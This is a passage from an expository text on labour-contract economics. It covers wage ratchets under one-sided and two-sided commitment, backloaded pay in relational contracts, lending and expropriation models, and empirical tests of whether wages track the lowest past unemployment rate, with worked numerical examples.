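The bond works because she commits herself before she knows how things will turn out. A rule about when she may leave can have the same effect. Krueger and Uhlig discuss a model by Phelan (1995) in which people can leave only at the beginning of a period, before they learn their income for it. If everyone could observe incomes in that model, the contracts would provide full insurance, because nobody would want to give up a steady income without knowing whether it was a good year to leave. A long enough notice period would do much the same for a worker.

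Bonds are rare partly because the worker needs the money before she is paid. The bond of 4 is 40 per cent of a period's wage, and in the model she has no savings and cannot borrow. If she set the money aside in the first period, she would live on 6 in that period and 14 in the next, which with logarithmic utility is worse for her than having no contract. A worker with enough savings to post the bond easily would also need the firm's insurance less, because she could draw on her savings in a bad year.

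A bond also makes the firm's promise harder to trust. When the worker's output is low, a firm that holds a bond owes her 14 for work worth 6, compared with 8.67 without a bond. Thomas and Worrall note that a firm whose commitment is less than complete may be tempted to take the payment and then break the agreement. A firm that keeps its promises only to protect its reputation might pay 8.67 but not 14, and a worker who suspected this would be right to refuse the bond. Bonds also have the same drawback as exit fees for workers who have to quit because of illness, and the law may restrict bonds.

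## When can the wage fall after all?

The ratchet rule assumes that the firm keeps paying even when it would gain by ending the contract. In the running example, the firm pays 82 to a worker who produces 60. A firm that could leave would cut her pay instead. Pay can also fall at a fully committed firm if the firm is more patient than the worker, its owners dislike risk, or it runs short of money.

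### The firm can leave too

In the 1988 model of Thomas and Worrall, either side can leave but must then trade at the spot wage. The firm makes no profit there, so it stays as long as the rest of the contract has an expected profit of at least zero. This gives each state a ceiling wage $\overline{w}_s$, the highest wage at which the firm will stay, as well as a floor wage $\underline{w}_s$. The argument that pay rises only when the worker's participation constraint binds now has a counterpart: pay falls only when the firm's constraint binds. When state $s$ arrives, the new wage is

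$$w_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\underline{w}_s & \text{if } w_t<\underline{w}_s\\ w_t & \text{if } \underline{w}_s\le w_t\le\overline{w}_s\\ \overline{w}_s & \text{if } w_t>\overline{w}_s.\end{cases}$$

*Replication of Figure 1*, a programming exercise based on the 1988 paper, computes these intervals for a two-state example. The spot wage is 1 in a bad year and 4 in a good year, both kinds of year are equally likely, and the worker's utility is the square root of her wage.

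Thomas and Worrall prove that the floor in the worst state and the ceiling in the best state equal the spot wages, here 1 and 4. At the bad-year floor, the worker's constraint binds, and it will bind again next year whatever happens, because no other floor is lower. She expects no later gain from the contract, so she must earn at least the spot wage now. The same reasoning applies to the firm at the good-year ceiling.

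That leaves the bad-year ceiling, $x$, and the good-year floor, $y$. Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 and $x$ is below $y$, so that the wage moves between the two. In a bad year, the firm pays $x$ for work worth 1 and is just willing to stay. It puts up with the loss because a good year may follow, when it will pay $y$ for work worth 4. If $F$ is the firm's expected profit at the start of a good year, then

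$$F=(4-y)+0.45F,\qquad x-1=0.45F.$$

The 0.45 is the discount factor times the probability of a good year. The worker is in the opposite position. She gives up some utility in a good year because she expects to gain in bad ones. If $G$ is what the contract is worth to her at the start of a bad year, over and above the spot market, then

$$G=(\sqrt{x}-1)+0.45G,\qquad 2-\sqrt{y}=0.45G.$$

The solution is $x=2.07$ and $y=2.70$, so the sustainable wages run from 1 to 2.07 in a bad year and from 2.70 to 4 in a good one. The contract removes most of the variation in the spot wage, but pay still falls by about a quarter whenever a bad year follows a good one.

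The next table applies the rule for three discount factors to a worker who starts at the bad-year floor. The last column shows the case where the firm is committed and the worker would still have to live on the spot wage after leaving.

| Year | Spot wage | Both can leave, factor 0.80 | Both can leave, factor 0.90 | Both can leave, factor 0.95 | Firm committed, factor 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
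| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.70 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.70 | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.07 | 2.33 | 2.40 |

With a factor of 0.90, the committed firm pays less in year 3 than the firm that can leave. The worker accepts 2.40 from the committed firm because she will keep it in bad years. The other firm must offer her 2.70 because she knows it will cut her pay to 2.07 in the next bad year.

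If the discount factor is above about 0.92, the two intervals overlap, and the wage eventually settles at a level that both sides accept in every year, though it may fall once before then. With a factor of 0.95, the bad-year ceiling is 2.43, so a worker who earns 3.50 in a good year has her wage cut to 2.43 in the first bad year and keeps that wage from then on.

If the factor is below about 0.83, there is no insurance at all. Each side has to give something up now and wait for the other to return it, so both must be patient. With equally likely good and bad years and a discount factor $\beta$, some insurance is possible only if

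$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2-\beta}\right)^2>\frac{u'(\text{good-year spot wage})}{u'(\text{bad-year spot wage})}.$$

The fraction $\beta/(2-\beta)$ appears twice because both sides have to wait. The right-hand side is lower when the spot wage varies more and the worker therefore needs insurance more. In the running example, with spot wages of 60 and 100, the right-hand side is 0.77 and the left-hand side only 0.67. If the firm could leave as freely as the worker, they could not agree on any insurance, even if whoever broke the agreement had to trade at the spot wage forever. Any insurance would require a discount factor above 0.94. A committed firm here insures the worker fully from her first good year on, although she loses nothing by moving to a rival.

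### How much commitment the firm needs

The firm may be only partly committed to the contract. Suppose it loses an amount $C$ if it leaves, perhaps through a court award or damage to its reputation. It then stays as long as its expected profit from the contract is at least $-C$.

In the two-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, a firm that pays a constant wage $w$ has an expected profit of $23.5-10w$ at the start of a bad year. The bad-year ceiling is therefore

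$$\overline{w}_{\text{bad}}=2.35+\frac{C}{10},$$

as long as this is at least 2.40, so that the wage need not rise again in a good year. The formula gives 2.40 when $C$ is about 0.53, roughly a fifth of what the worker produces in an average year. With that much to lose, the firm pays exactly the wages in the table's last column: 1 until the first good year and 2.40 ever after. A firm that could never leave would pay her the same.

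The firm can credibly promise a higher wage only if it would lose more by leaving. To keep paying 3.50 through a bad year, it would have to lose 11.5 by leaving, more than four years of average output. Each unit added to $C$ raises the ceiling by 0.1, without limit. Under one-sided commitment, which Thomas and Worrall assume in their 2007 survey, $C$ is infinite and the intervals have no ceiling.

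If a firm is restrained by its reputation, the ratchet holds only up to a certain wage. The workers most at risk of a cut are those paid furthest above their current output, because they joined at an unusually good time or once had an excellent outside offer.

These calculations also assume that a worker who leaves cannot get another long-term contract. If she could sign an equally good one elsewhere at no cost, and the firm could leave too, the contract could provide no insurance. A committed firm can prevent this by charging an entry premium, but a firm that is free to leave could keep the premium and end the contract. Thomas and Worrall describe two models, by Sigouin (2004) and Rudanko (2006), in which some insurance survives because a worker who quits may be unemployed for a time. This risk discourages workers from quitting even though new employers don't hold it against them.

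Advance payments help less when the firm can also leave. In a model by Gauthier, Poitevin and González (1997) that Thomas and Worrall discuss, the worker can pay the firm before either of them learns the state of the world. This makes her less inclined to leave in a good year, but the firm will stay only if the rest of the contract is worth at least as much as the money it would keep by leaving. The firm may also pay in advance when it has less to gain from the contract than the worker does. The wage floors and ceilings then depend on the latest advance payment, so the past can affect the wage even when a constraint binds.

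### When the firm is more patient than the worker

Return to a fully committed firm, and suppose that it discounts the future less than the worker does. As before, $\beta$ is her discount factor and $1/R$ is the firm's. If the firm makes the same small change as in the proof of the ratchet rule, raising next year's wage by $\Delta$ in a state with probability $\pi$ and cutting this year's wage to match, its expected profit changes by

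$$\pi\Delta\left[\beta\,\frac{u'(w_{t+1})}{u'(w_t)}-\frac1R\right].$$

If her participation constraint is slack in that state, the firm can also make the opposite change. The contract can be the best one only if neither change is profitable, so the bracket must be zero:

$$\frac{u'(w_{t+1})}{u'(w_t)}=\frac{1/R}{\beta}.$$

Between dates when her constraint binds, her marginal utility is therefore multiplied each year by the ratio of the firm's discount factor to hers. If the firm is more patient than she is, the ratio is above 1 and her pay falls. She wants some of her money early, and the firm is willing to pay her more now in return for paying less later.

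With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is $1/w$, so the wage is multiplied by $\beta R$ each year. If the firm's discount factor is 0.97 and the worker's is 0.95, pay falls by about 2.1 per cent a year, or 19 per cent over ten years, unless she gets a new outside offer. If her utility is instead the square root of her wage, pay falls by about 4.1 per cent a year, because she minds uneven pay less.

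For logarithmic utility, the ratchet rule becomes

$$w_{t+1}=\max\left(\beta R\,w_t,\ \underline{w}_{s_{t+1}}\right).$$

If the floor wages stay at 10, 8, 12, 9 and 15, as in the earlier example, the contract wages are now 10, 9.79, 12, 11.75 and 15 instead of 10, 10, 12, 12 and 15. The ratchet is weaker because each raise gradually wears off. A wage that an outside offer has forced up to 12 would take about 14 years to fall to a floor of 9. The wage no longer depends only on the highest past floor, because a lower but more recent one may matter more.

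If the worker is the more patient side, the wage still never falls, but it rises even between outside offers.

Krueger and Uhlig (2022), in *Neoclassical Growth with Long-Term One-Sided Commitment Contracts*, derive the same drift for a whole economy. As in their earlier paper, only the insurers can commit. A household's income from work is either high or zero. The household hands this income to an insurer, which pays for its consumption. Krueger and Uhlig suggest that the insurer can also represent an employer with a long-term wage contract.

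In their model, time is continuous and utility is logarithmic. Let $\rho$ be the rate at which households discount the future, $r$ the interest rate, $\xi$ the rate at which households lose a high income, and $\nu$ the rate at which they regain it. A household with high income $\zeta$ consumes

$$c_h=\frac{\rho+\nu}{\rho+\nu+\xi}\,\zeta$$

and pays the rest as an insurance premium. If its income stops, its consumption does not drop at once. After a time $\tau$ without income, it consumes

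$$c(\tau)=c_h\,e^{-(\rho-r)\tau}.$$

When the income returns, consumption jumps back to $c_h$.

For example, suppose high income is 100 a year and lasts an average of ten years, while spells without income last an average of two. If $\rho$ is 5 per cent and $r$ is 3 per cent, a household with high income consumes about 84.6 and pays a premium of 15.4. After one year without income it consumes 82.9, and after five years 76.6. Households without income consume on average only about 4 per cent less than those with high income, because most regain their income before their consumption has fallen far.

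Consumption stays constant while income is high, although the household is impatient then too. If the insurer let consumption drift down, the household would leave and sign a new contract that started at $c_h$. Its participation constraint binds while its income is high and is slack while it has no income, when no other insurer would offer it any protection. If $r$ equalled $\rho$, the ratchet would hold exactly, and the household would consume 84.6 forever after its first spell of high income.

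Equal patience is a less natural starting point than it looks in a model of one firm and one worker. In Krueger and Uhlig's model, insurers invest premiums in capital, and the return on capital determines their discount rate. For a wide range of parameters, households save so much through their contracts that the interest rate falls below $\rho$. Greater income risk leads to more capital and a lower interest rate, so consumption declines faster once income stops. The size of this effect is uncertain because the model treats the economy's entire capital stock as insurance reserves, an assumption Krueger and Uhlig call "arguably extreme".

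### A firm that dislikes risk or runs short of money

Suppose the firm is a small business with one employee, and its owner lives on the profit. The owner now dislikes risk too. If output is $y$ and the owner's utility from profit is $v(y-w)$, an efficient contract satisfies

$$\lambda\,u'(w)=v'(y-w).$$

If the owner is committed and both sides are equally patient, the worker's weight $\lambda$ still never falls, but her wage can, because the owner no longer bears the whole loss when output drops. If both have logarithmic utility and $\lambda$ is 4, the worker always gets four fifths of output. She earns 80 when output is 100 and 48 when it is 60, a drop of 40 per cent. An outside offer would permanently raise her weight and her share. With other utility functions, the share can also vary while the weight is constant.

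A large firm can avoid much of this. If its workers have their good and bad years at different times, total profit hardly changes, and the firm can keep each wage steady. Shocks that hit all its workers at once are harder to absorb.

The same distinction matters for a firm that is willing to pay but may not have the money. In the running example, the firm keeps 18 from the worker's output in her first good year, which grows with interest to 20 by the next year. If that year is bad, the firm owes her 82 but has only the 60 she produces and the 20 in reserve, so it is 2 short. A firm with one worker and no other funds therefore has an even chance of being unable to pay the promised wage in the first year after the raise.

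With many such workers whose good and bad years are independent, the firm is safe. Average output per worker is 80 and each wage is 82, so the firm is short 2 per worker each year. Interest on the reserve of 18 per worker covers exactly that amount, so the reserve never shrinks. Krueger and Uhlig rely on this kind of averaging within each insurer, or on insurers covering one another. If all the workers had a bad year together, the large firm would face the same problem as the small one.

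If the wage falls only because the firm is short of money, it recovers when the shortage ends. Suppose a committed firm normally pays 82 but can find only 70 in one bad year, and that it can do nothing in advance to ease the shortage. The wage falls to 70 that year, but the worker's weight has not changed, so the best contract returns her to 82 as soon as the firm has the money. If the firm had instead threatened to leave unless she took 70, her weight would have fallen, and her pay would have stayed at 70 until her own constraint forced it up again.

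A firm that is short of money now but expects to have more later would also like to pay less at first and more later, in effect borrowing from its workers. Thomas and Worrall cite a model by Michelacci and Quadrini (2005), which combines long-term contracts with limits on firms' borrowing, as a possible explanation for why fast-growing firms pay lower wages.

### A worker who can save or borrow

A worker whose pay never falls has no reason to save. Neither does a worker whose pay drifts down because the firm is more patient than she is, even if she can earn the firm's interest rate. Saving one unit gives her $R$ units next year, which are worth $\beta R\,u'(w_{t+1})$ to her today. While her constraint is slack, this equals $u'(w_t)$, the value of spending the unit now. If an outside offer raises her pay, saving is worth less than spending. The option to save therefore doesn't change the path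 of her pay.

When both sides can leave, the worker does have a reason to save. In the two-state example, a worker who earns 2.70 in a good year has an even chance of earning 2.07 next year and no chance of earning more than 2.70, so she would like to save. Thomas and Worrall note that savings can replace payments in advance, except at the start of the contract. But if she can keep her savings after leaving, living on the spot wage becomes easier, and the threat of it does less to keep her in the contract. The ceilings and floors would then have to depend on her savings, and the simple interval rule would no longer describe her pay.

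Borrowing makes more difference to the one-sided contract. Thomas and Worrall acknowledge that ruling it out is "not an innocuous assumption", because a partly insured worker may want a loan even on poor terms. In the two-period career where she produces 10 at first and then either 14 or 6, suppose she can borrow without interest and cannot escape the debt by changing jobs. The firm can then pay her 6 in the first period and 14 in the second, whatever she produces, and still break even on average. She borrows 4, repays it from the 14, and consumes 10 in both periods, which is the full insurance she would get if she could commit to staying.

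Her wage still never falls, but it now rises from 6 to 14 even when her output is low and no rival would pay her more than 6. Pay therefore no longer rises only to match an outside offer. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1986), whose model Thomas and Worrall summarize, similarly find that when borrowing is possible but imperfect, pay can rise in the second period whether or not the worker turns out to be productive. The result depends on the lender's ability to collect. A worker who cannot commit to staying in a job may also be unable to commit to repaying a loan, in which case the original contract applies again.

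### Hours and effort

So far the worker has supplied a fixed amount of labour. If her hours can vary, her hourly wage may fall even though the ratchet still works. Thomas and Worrall show that the best contract still sets hours efficiently, so she works until another hour of leisure is worth as much to her as what she would produce in that hour. If her enjoyment of consumption doesn't depend on how much she works, her earnings stay constant as long as her weight does. When her output per hour rises and no outside offer binds, she works longer for the same pay, so her hourly wage falls.

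For example, a worker who earns 800 a week for 40 hours gets 20 an hour. If she works 44 hours a week in a productive year and no outside offer raises her earnings, her hourly pay falls to about 18.20. A better outside offer in the same year would raise her earnings and reduce the extra hours, so her hourly pay could rise or fall. An economist who looked only at hourly wages could therefore see a pay cut even though the firm had kept its promise.

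Effort is harder to handle than hours. In Thomas and Worrall's 1988 model, a worker who stays always supplies the same amount of labour, so her pay only has to insure her and keep her from leaving. If working hard is costly to her, the contract must also give her a reason to do it. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts Redux* (Thomas and Worrall, 2023) discusses the limitations of the 1988 model and its connection to research on relational contracts with an observable cost of effort. Relational contracts are informal agreements that the parties keep for the sake of their future dealings.

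## Why are rewards put off, and where does the delay end?

A firm that only has to keep a worker from leaving raises her pay when she gets a better offer. If it also has to stop her from shirking, it has a reason to raise her pay even without one. It promises to pay her well later, and she works hard now to avoid losing the job before then. Economists call this backloading.

Insurance and incentives can both make pay rise. Under insurance, both sides would have preferred a steady wage from the start, so raises depend on the labour market. Under incentives, the delay is useful in itself, so the parties plan the raises in advance and tie them mainly to time in the job. They would do so even if the worker were indifferent to risk and her outside option never changed.

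In 1981, Edward Lazear used the incentive argument to explain why pay can rise with seniority faster than output does. The firm pays a worker less than she produces when she is young and more when she is old. If it catches her shirking, it fires her, and she loses the high pay still to come. The early shortfall works like a bond, except that she needs no cash to post it. It also resembles an entry premium, which buys protection against low output, but Lazear's worker gets her money back by doing her job. Late in her career, she earns more per hour than she produces, so she would like to work more hours than is worthwhile, and the firm has to limit them.

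Rewards can be delayed even when nobody is free to break the agreement. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) find that competing lenders often make a borrower consume too late, even though both sides in their model are fully committed once she accepts a contract. Her patience varies, and only she knows how patient she is. Lenders offer a patient borrower better terms but delay the consumption that comes with them, so that an impatient borrower won't claim those terms. This reason for delay has no bearing on how a firm motivates someone who can walk away.

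### Why the delay cannot go on forever

*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) works out where backloading ends. In its model, a principal and an agent, such as a firm and a worker, make a new agreement each period. The principal must honour the current agreement but may decline to deal with the agent in the next period, while the agent can break the current agreement whenever she likes. The principal is therefore less committed than a firm that is bound in every future circumstance.

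In Ray's employment example, the worker receives a wage $w_t$ and is supposed to work $h_t$ hours, which produce $h_t$ units of output. The effort costs her $e(h_t)$, so her payoff for the period is $w_t-e(h_t)$. She is indifferent to risk. If she shirks, she keeps the wage and avoids the effort, but from the next period on she gets only a punishment payoff of $v$ per period, perhaps because the firm fires her. Let $V_t$ be her continuation value, $P_t$ the firm's expected discounted profit from date $t$ on, and $\beta$ their common discount factor. The agreement holds together if, at every date,

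$$V_t\ge w_t+\frac{\beta v}{1-\beta},\qquad P_t\ge 0.$$

The first condition stops the worker from shirking. The second stops the firm from ending the relationship.

Suppose the firm cuts today's wage by $\beta x$ and raises the next one by $x$. Neither side gains or loses in present value, but the worker now gains $\beta x$ less by shirking today, so she has a reason to work a little longer. Her temptation to shirk next period is unchanged, because her wage and her continuation value both rise by $x$. If her hours were below the efficient level, the extra output is worth more than the leisure she gives up, so the original agreement left a gain that the two could have shared.

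This change is impossible if today's wage is already as low as it can go, or if the firm expects no profit from the next period on, because it would then rather leave than pay the extra $x$. Ray considers a minimum wage that just compensates the worker for her effort, so that $w_t\ge e(h_t)$. If she were paid only that minimum forever, she would have no future reward to lose, so she would take the wage and shirk. Her pay must therefore exceed the minimum in some period, and in an efficient agreement this can happen only if the firm expects no profit from the next period on.

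Once the principal expects no further profit, an efficient agreement must give the agent as much as any self-enforcing agreement can. Ray's main theorem is that after finitely many dates, every efficient agreement continues in the way that is best for the agent, however much bargaining power the principal had at the start. The theorem assumes that extra pay is worth no more to an agent who breaks the agreement than to one who keeps it.

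The theorem also covers risk-averse workers, who are worse off when their pay is uneven. Suppose that the firm is risk-neutral and its expected profit stayed positive forever. Across the dates when the worker earns more than the minimum, her pay could never fall, because a falling wage is as wasteful here as under the ratchet rule. Her pay also has an upper bound, so it would approach a limit. Moving a little pay from one date to another would then do her almost no harm, but it would still improve incentives. Both parties would agree to the change, so the original agreement could not have been efficient.

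### An example with numbers

Let the effort cost of working $h$ hours be $h^2/2$, the discount factor 0.5 and the punishment payoff 0.1 per period. An extra hour produces 1 and raises the worker's effort cost by $h$, so the efficient number of hours is 1.

In the agreement that is best for the worker, the firm pays her everything she produces, so $w=h$. The condition that stops her from shirking becomes

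$$0.5h-\frac{h^2}{2}\ge 0.05,$$

and the largest solution is $h=0.887$. She could not credibly promise to work 1. With a wage of 1, honest work would be worth $(1-0.5)/(1-0.5)=1$ to her over her lifetime, while shirking would give her the wage of 1 now and another 0.1 in discounted future payoffs.

If the firm has all the bargaining power at the start, its best agreement looks like this:

| Period | Hours | Wage | Firm's profit in the period | Worker's continuation value | Firm's expected future profit, including this period |
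|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.144 | 0.393 | 0.244 | 0.642 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.388 | 0.493 | 0.488 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.012 | 0.975 | 0.012 |
| 4 and later | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0 | 0.987 | 0 |

In the first two periods, the wage only covers the cost of the worker's effort, so she works for later rewards. Her continuation value doubles each period because all her gains lie ahead and a discount factor of 0.5 halves their value for each period she waits. As the good years get closer, she has more to lose by shirking, so the firm can ask for longer hours. Ray calls these two periods the initial phase. Period 3 is a transition, needed because time is divided into whole periods. In the mature phase, which begins in period 4, hours and pay no longer change.

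The firm's current profit rises before it collapses, although its expected future profit falls throughout. The worker goes from wanting fewer hours to wanting more. In period 1 she earns about 0.27 per hour and at that rate would choose to work only 0.27, half of what the firm demands. In the mature phase she earns 1 per hour and would like to work 1, but the firm offers only 0.887, which is still more than she worked in any earlier phase.

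Even a firm with all the power gives her a value of 0.244 at the start, more than the 0.2 she would get from a lifetime of the punishment payoff. The firm could give her less, but she would then have less to lose and would work fewer hours.

### What bargaining power changes

If the worker has all the bargaining power, the mature phase starts at once and there is no backloading. If she has only some and can insist on a starting value of 0.6, she works 0.887 from the first day. She earns 0.5 in the first period and 0.887 from the second period on, so only the first wage reflects the bargain.

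Without a minimum wage, the initial phase lasts at most one period. A firm that had to give the worker a value of only 0.2 would pay her 0.1 for 0.887 hours of work in the first period, which leaves her worse off in that period than if she had stayed at home. It would then move her to the mature terms in the second period.

Ray concludes from this that an economist who observes only long-standing relationships can learn little about who had the power when they began, because that information is in the initial phase. He also conjectures that the theorem extends to larger groups. If only some members can break the agreement, it should be efficient from some date on for those members considered by themselves.

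The worker's starting power can have a lasting effect if both sides are patient enough for efficient hours to be possible. In the example, this requires a discount factor of at least about 0.56. With a factor of 0.6, any constant wage between 0.93 and 1 induces the worker to work the efficient number of hours. More backloading would gain nothing, so a firm with a strong starting position can keep up to 0.07 per period forever. In this case, Ray's theorem guarantees only that the agreement eventually becomes either fully efficient or the best one for the agent. With a factor below 0.2, the worker cannot be trusted to work at all.

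The delay also depends on how strongly the firm can commit. Suppose the discount factor is again 0.5, but the firm can bind itself at every future date, even when it expects to lose money from then on. It could pay 0.9 in the first period and 1.1 in every later one, and the worker would always work 1. The firm loses 0.1 in each later period, and the 0.1 it keeps in the first period exactly covers the discounted losses. This is Lazear's pattern of low pay early and high pay late, even though the worker has all the bargaining power here. Ray's firm would leave after the first period, so it can never credibly promise future pay worth more than the worker's future output.

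### Loans and foreign investment

A borrower who can run off with a lender's money is in the same position as a worker who can shirk. *Optimal Lending Contracts and Firm Dynamics* (Albuquerque and Hopenhayn, 2004) studies an entrepreneur with a project but no wealth and a fully committed lender. In the paper's introductory example, the entrepreneur can steal the project's working capital, which covers running costs such as materials. The lender can therefore advance only as much working capital as the entrepreneur's stake in the project is worth to her.

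Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and the project costs 56 to set up. With working capital of $k$, it earns $0.24k-0.0012k^2$ a year after repaying that capital with interest. The most profitable amount of capital is 100, which yields 12 a year, worth 120 at that interest rate. If the lender advanced 100 at the outset, the entrepreneur would take the money and leave, because her stake in the project would be worth only 64 after repaying the set-up cost.

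The best contract starts with working capital of about 60. The entrepreneur takes no dividends, and all the profit goes toward repaying the set-up loan. Her stake grows at the interest rate, and the working capital grows with it: 60, 66, 72.6, 79.9, 87.8, 96.6 and, in the seventh year, 100. From then on she can take dividends of 10 a year. The delay ends when the project reaches its efficient scale, even though the lender still has a claim on it.

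Governments can likewise seize foreign property. Between 1960 and 1976, at least 1,535 foreign firms had to give up their holdings in 76 developing countries. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) shows that under this threat, investment starts too low and rises over time, while the investor's expected future returns decline. The political economist Raymond Vernon had called this decline the obsolescing bargain, and others had attributed it to the investor's sunk costs. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the decline occurs even when capital wears out every period, so that no costs are sunk.

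In the 1990 working-paper version, Thomas and Worrall (1990) solve an example with two equally likely kinds of year. An investment of $I$ yields $4\sqrt I$ in a good year and nothing in a bad one, and the efficient investment is 1. The investor has all the initial bargaining power. The host country can seize the whole output in any year, but it then gets no further investment. For two of their discount factors, investment depends as follows on how many good years have passed:

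| Discount factor | No good year yet | After one | After two | After three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.875 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1 |

Nothing changes after a bad year, because there was nothing to seize. In a good year, the host is tempted to break the agreement, so the investor has to promise it more in the future. With a discount factor of 0.625, the host receives nothing in the first good year, 1.10 in the second and 1.98 in every later one. Rewards for good behaviour can therefore depend on events as well as time, though here the event is the host's temptation rather than an offer from a rival investor.

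The end point depends on whether the host would refrain from seizing efficient output if it received all the profit. At an investment of 1, expected profit is 1 per period, so the investor could give the host at most 2 in each good year. With a discount factor of $\beta$, the host would leave the output alone if

$$2+\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\ge 4,$$

which requires $\beta$ to be at least two thirds. Below that, investment stays too low forever and the investor ends up with no expected profit.

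### When the firm has promised too much

Delaying the worker's reward motivates her, but it also gives the firm a growing reason to replace her. At the start of period 3 in Ray's employment example, the firm expects only 0.012 from keeping its worker, but would expect 0.642 if it could replace her with a new worker on the original terms. She would foresee this and refuse to work for the promise of a later reward. Ray accepts that if replacement costs nothing, efficient agreements must be the same in every period, with no initial phase.

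He gives two reasons why the delay may survive. Other workers may see the firm betray one of its staff and then refuse to trust it. Or replacing a worker may be expensive because the firm has to find and train a new one. In the example, a replacement cost of 0.642 would protect the worker at every date. That is about 72 per cent of what a worker produces in a mature period, which seems plausible for skilled work if a period is a year, but much less plausible for work that anyone can learn in a week.

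Instead of dismissing the worker, the firm could demand a new bargain each period. If it always had its original bargaining power, her continuation value could never rise. Ray replies that this renegotiation would only move money from the worker to the firm, because no change could benefit both. She has no reason to agree to it, though that may not protect her if the firm can threaten to leave.

Ray's firm is still bound to pay the current wage. If it could refuse to, the mature phase could not last, because a firm with no future profit loses nothing by keeping the money. *Dynamic relational contracts with credit constraints* (Thomas and Worrall, 2010) examines a partnership in which both sides invest and either can seize part of the joint output. Backloading then works for at most one partner, and the initial division of the gains determines which. That partner consumes nothing at first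 and may invest more than the efficient amount. The extra output goes to the other partner, who can repay it with larger rewards later. The agreement eventually settles on terms that give the largest joint surplus both partners can be trusted to produce, rather than the best terms for one side.

### A worker with savings

Backloading works because the worker needs the later reward. If she can save, she may need it less as time goes on. Dilmé and Garrett (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, study a worker who dislikes uneven consumption and a firm that cannot commit to any payment. The firm sees her effort but not her savings. Each wage must be no larger than the profit the firm would lose by refusing to pay it:

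$$w_t\le\sum_{s=t+1}^{\infty}\beta^{s-t}(y_s-w_s),$$

where $y_s$ is her output.

The worker's most tempting plan is to work as agreed for some time, secretly save more than the firm expects, then stop working and live on her savings. The longer she has worked, the better she could live after quitting, and the less an extra payment is worth to her. Suppose she has logarithmic utility and an effort lowers it by 0.1 units. If she could quit and consume 10 per period for life, the firm must pay her slightly more than 1 for that effort. If she could consume 12, it must pay slightly more than 1.2.

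A firm that could commit would pay more each year for the same effort. Without commitment, rising pay reduces future profit, which lowers the largest wage the firm can credibly promise. Unless both sides are patient enough to sustain efficient effort, effort stays constant for a time, then effort and pay both fall in every later period. Each fall reduces future profit further. In Ray's example the worker's hours only rise, but that worker has no savings and the firm must pay the current wage.

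The decline depends on the worker's savings being secret. If the firm can observe what she consumes, then under the best agreement she spends heavily at first and runs down her savings, and the firm stops paying her if she doesn't. As she gets poorer, pay matters more to her, so effort and pay both rise, and effort approaches an efficient level.

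## Do real wages track the best past labour market?

Economists can test the ratchet rule without seeing anyone's contract. If firms can commit and workers can't, a worker's pay should depend on the best labour market since she joined, even if that was years ago. Beaudry and DiNardo tested this on American data in *The Effect of Implicit Contracts on the Movement of Wages* (1991), using the unemployment rate to measure how good the market was.

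Each assumption about commitment implies that wages depend on a different unemployment rate. If both the firm and the worker are bound, the firm fixes the wage when the worker joins, so the rate in that year matters. If neither is bound, the worker earns what she currently produces, so today's rate matters. If only the firm is bound, the lowest rate since she joined matters, because rival employers offered the most when unemployment was lowest.

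Suppose two equally able workers do the same job. The first joined when unemployment was 8 per cent. Unemployment then fell to 5 per cent, and had risen to 7 per cent when the second joined. If neither side can commit, the two now earn the same. If both sides can commit, the second worker earns more, because unemployment was lower when she joined. If only firms can commit, the first worker earns more, because her employer had to match the offers she could get when unemployment was 5 per cent.

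The theory concerns productivity, so Beaudry and DiNardo had to connect it to unemployment. In their model, people without a contract can work in a second sector, where each extra worker adds less than the one before. Newcomers must find a year in that sector as attractive as signing a contract immediately. So when contracts pay well, the second sector must pay well too, which requires that few people work there. Beaudry and DiNardo treat having few people in that sector as low unemployment. Thomas and Worrall find it hard to interpret the sector as leisure or housework, because its returns fall as more people enter it.

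The regression for worker $j$, who started in year $\tau$ and has been in the job for $t$ years, is

$$\ln w_{j,\tau+t}=\alpha_1X_{j,\tau+t}+\alpha_2\,C(\tau,t)+\varepsilon_{j,\tau+t}.$$

Here $w$ is the real wage, and $X$ contains characteristics such as schooling, experience, time in the job, industry and union membership. $C$ is one of the three unemployment rates, or all three together. The data come from the Current Population Survey and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same American households over time.

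The lowest rate was clearly the best predictor of wages. Thomas and Worrall report that a one-percentage-point fall in it was associated with wages 3 to 8 per cent higher, and that its coefficient was much larger than the other two in every specification. In some specifications with all three rates, it was the only one with a significant effect in the expected direction. This implies that the first of the two workers above earns roughly 6 to 16 per cent more than the newcomer.

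Other studies have typically related wages to current unemployment and found a weaker connection. Solon, Barsky and Parker (1994), for instance, found that a one-point fall in unemployment raised the real wages of men who stayed in their jobs by 1.2 per cent. But the lowest unemployment rate since a worker joined can have a large effect on individual wages without explaining much of how average wages move over the business cycle, because it often stays the same for years while current unemployment goes up and down.

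### Repeating the test

Unemployment and wages may each follow a trend over time, so a comparison across years could mistake one trend for the effect of the other. Grant (2003), in a replication also titled *The Effect of Implicit Contracts on the Movement of Wages*, added a separate term for each year so that the estimate depended only on differences between workers in the same year. Grant used six groups from the National Longitudinal Surveys, covering 1966 to 1998, and also allowed for complicated effects of time in the job. The lowest unemployment rate still mattered, but current unemployment mattered more than Beaudry and DiNardo had found.

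The Panel Study records job tenure inaccurately, so a researcher may look for the lowest unemployment rate over the wrong years. To avoid this problem, Shin and Shin (2007), as summarized by Thomas and Worrall, used only the current rate. They allowed its effect to differ between three kinds of period: when unemployment was rising, when it was falling but still above its previous minimum for the job, and when it fell below that minimum.

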